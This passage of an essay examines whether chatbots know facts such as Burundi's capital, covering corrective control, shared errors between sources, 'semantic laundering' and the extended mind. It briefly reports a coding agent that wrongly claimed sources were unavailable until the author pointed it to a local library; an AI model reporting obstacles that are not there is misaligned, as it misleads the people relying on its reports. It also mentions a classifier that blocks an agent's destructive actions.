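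A robot has less of an advantage on the question about Rwanda than on whether a pot is full of water. It could drive south from Kigali, recording its position by satellite, until it reached a river or a road barrier, but it would have to learn from a sign or an official that the land beyond is called Burundi. Borders depend on what people have agreed, so even someone standing at one relies partly on words. Unlike the contents of Shanahan's pot, most of what people know about political geography can't be checked just by looking.

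Systems in use in 2026 combine several of these abilities. Reynolds describes coding systems that write a program, run it, read the error message and revise the program. Anthropic's Claude Code can load notes about a project in later sessions, and OpenAI offers a way to store the state of a conversation, so a correction can outlast one chat without changing the weights. Anthropic has described a coding agent that submits each proposed action to a separate classifier, which blocks actions it classifies as destructive or irreversible. That classifier checks whether actions are safe, but a system could use the same arrangement to check whether statements are true.

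A system with such abilities may not use them well. While Reynolds was preparing his paper, a coding agent reported that some sources were unavailable, and he had to direct it to a library of references on his own computer.

### When looking something up isn't a check

Reynolds's main argument is that having words about the world is different from being able to correct mistakes about it. He calls the second ability corrective control and says it has five requirements. If Burundi moved its capital again and a chatbot searched the web before answering, they would be roughly these:

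1. News of the move has to reach the system.
2. The system has to detect that the news conflicts with its answer.
3. The source must not merely repeat the model's own error.
4. The conflict has to be specific enough to show what needs changing.
5. The system has to change its answer in time, and for the better.

A search can fail at any of these points. The search engine may have an old copy of the page, return only half of the relevant passage, or find a page that resembles the question in wording but doesn't answer it. The model may also receive the right page and still repeat the old answer. Reynolds compares this to everyone ignoring a separate monitor that correctly warns of a fault in a thermometer.

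The third requirement is easy to overlook, because an accurate source can still be a poor check if it shares the model's mistakes. Suppose BOT gets 10 out of 100 district capitals wrong. A second copy of the model also gets 10 wrong, including 8 of the same mistakes. A printed gazetteer has 10 errors too, but shares only one with BOT. Comparing BOT with its copy would expose 2 of its 10 mistakes, while comparing it with the gazetteer would expose 9. The gazetteer would also disagree with BOT in 9 cases where BOT was right, so the system would still have to find out which source was right in each case.

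Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe what happens when software ignores this problem. In their example, a language model sends a task to a tool called a risk expert, which is itself a second language model. The tool replies "High risk", and the software records the reply as an observation. The claim then looks like evidence, although nobody has observed anything. They call this semantic laundering and compare it to Gettier's cases, because the system's justification for the claim has no connection with what would make it true.

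Their remedy is to label tools by the kind of result they give. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, provide information about the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations. Generators, such as language models, produce claims, which software shouldn't treat as observations. In the Burundi example, a query to a database of coordinates would be an observer, the program that compares latitudes would be a computation, and a chatbot presented as a geography expert would be a generator.

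The warning is useful, but the labels are too crude. A person typed the coordinates into the database, and a language model may have written the web page that a search finds. Romanchuk and Bondar would also rate every generator's claims as weak evidence, even those of a highly accurate model whose mistakes were unrelated to the first model's. By a similar rule, what Bob's teacher says about Burundi would be weak evidence, because she also interpreted what she had read. Their theorem that such systems inevitably justify themselves in a circle shows that a second model's claim can raise the status of the first's without any new observation, but not that the second model's claim is never evidence.

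Asking how many errors two sources share, as Reynolds does, therefore seems more useful than asking what kind of tool a source is. Neither paper reports an experiment on deployed systems, but Reynolds proposes one in medicine, in which researchers would give models a search tool, a measuring tool or both. Search should help mostly with questions covered by published guidelines, and measurement with questions about a particular patient. If search alone helped equally with both, that would be evidence against his account.

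### The model or the whole system

When a chatbot finds the right answer by searching, it isn't obvious what has the knowledge. Like Shanahan, Reynolds considers the whole system. He assigns corrective control to a system that includes any person whose check can still change the answer, but he says the system needn't be a thinker. He adds that it can't include every source anyone could consult, because then every chatbot would get credit for all of human science.

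The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some external records can count as part of a believer. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. In their view, Otto believes what is in the notebook even before he looks, because he relies on it as other people rely on memory. A chatbot's saved notes could play a similar role if the system loads and relies on them in every session. The argument gives less support for counting a web page that the system has never opened.

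When the system reads a page, the model still has to work out which words answer the question and connect them with the rest of the conversation. While the page is in its input, the model can also use the fact in further reasoning, for example to plan a journey to the new capital.

Turning off the search tool often shows what the model contributes. If asked for Rwanda's southern neighbour, a current model would almost certainly still answer "Burundi", so the information is in its weights and searching only adds a way to check it. If asked for the capital of a country that changed its capital last week, the model would give the old one. In that case, Alice could say that the product can find out the capital, but it would be misleading to tell her that the model inside it knows the answer.
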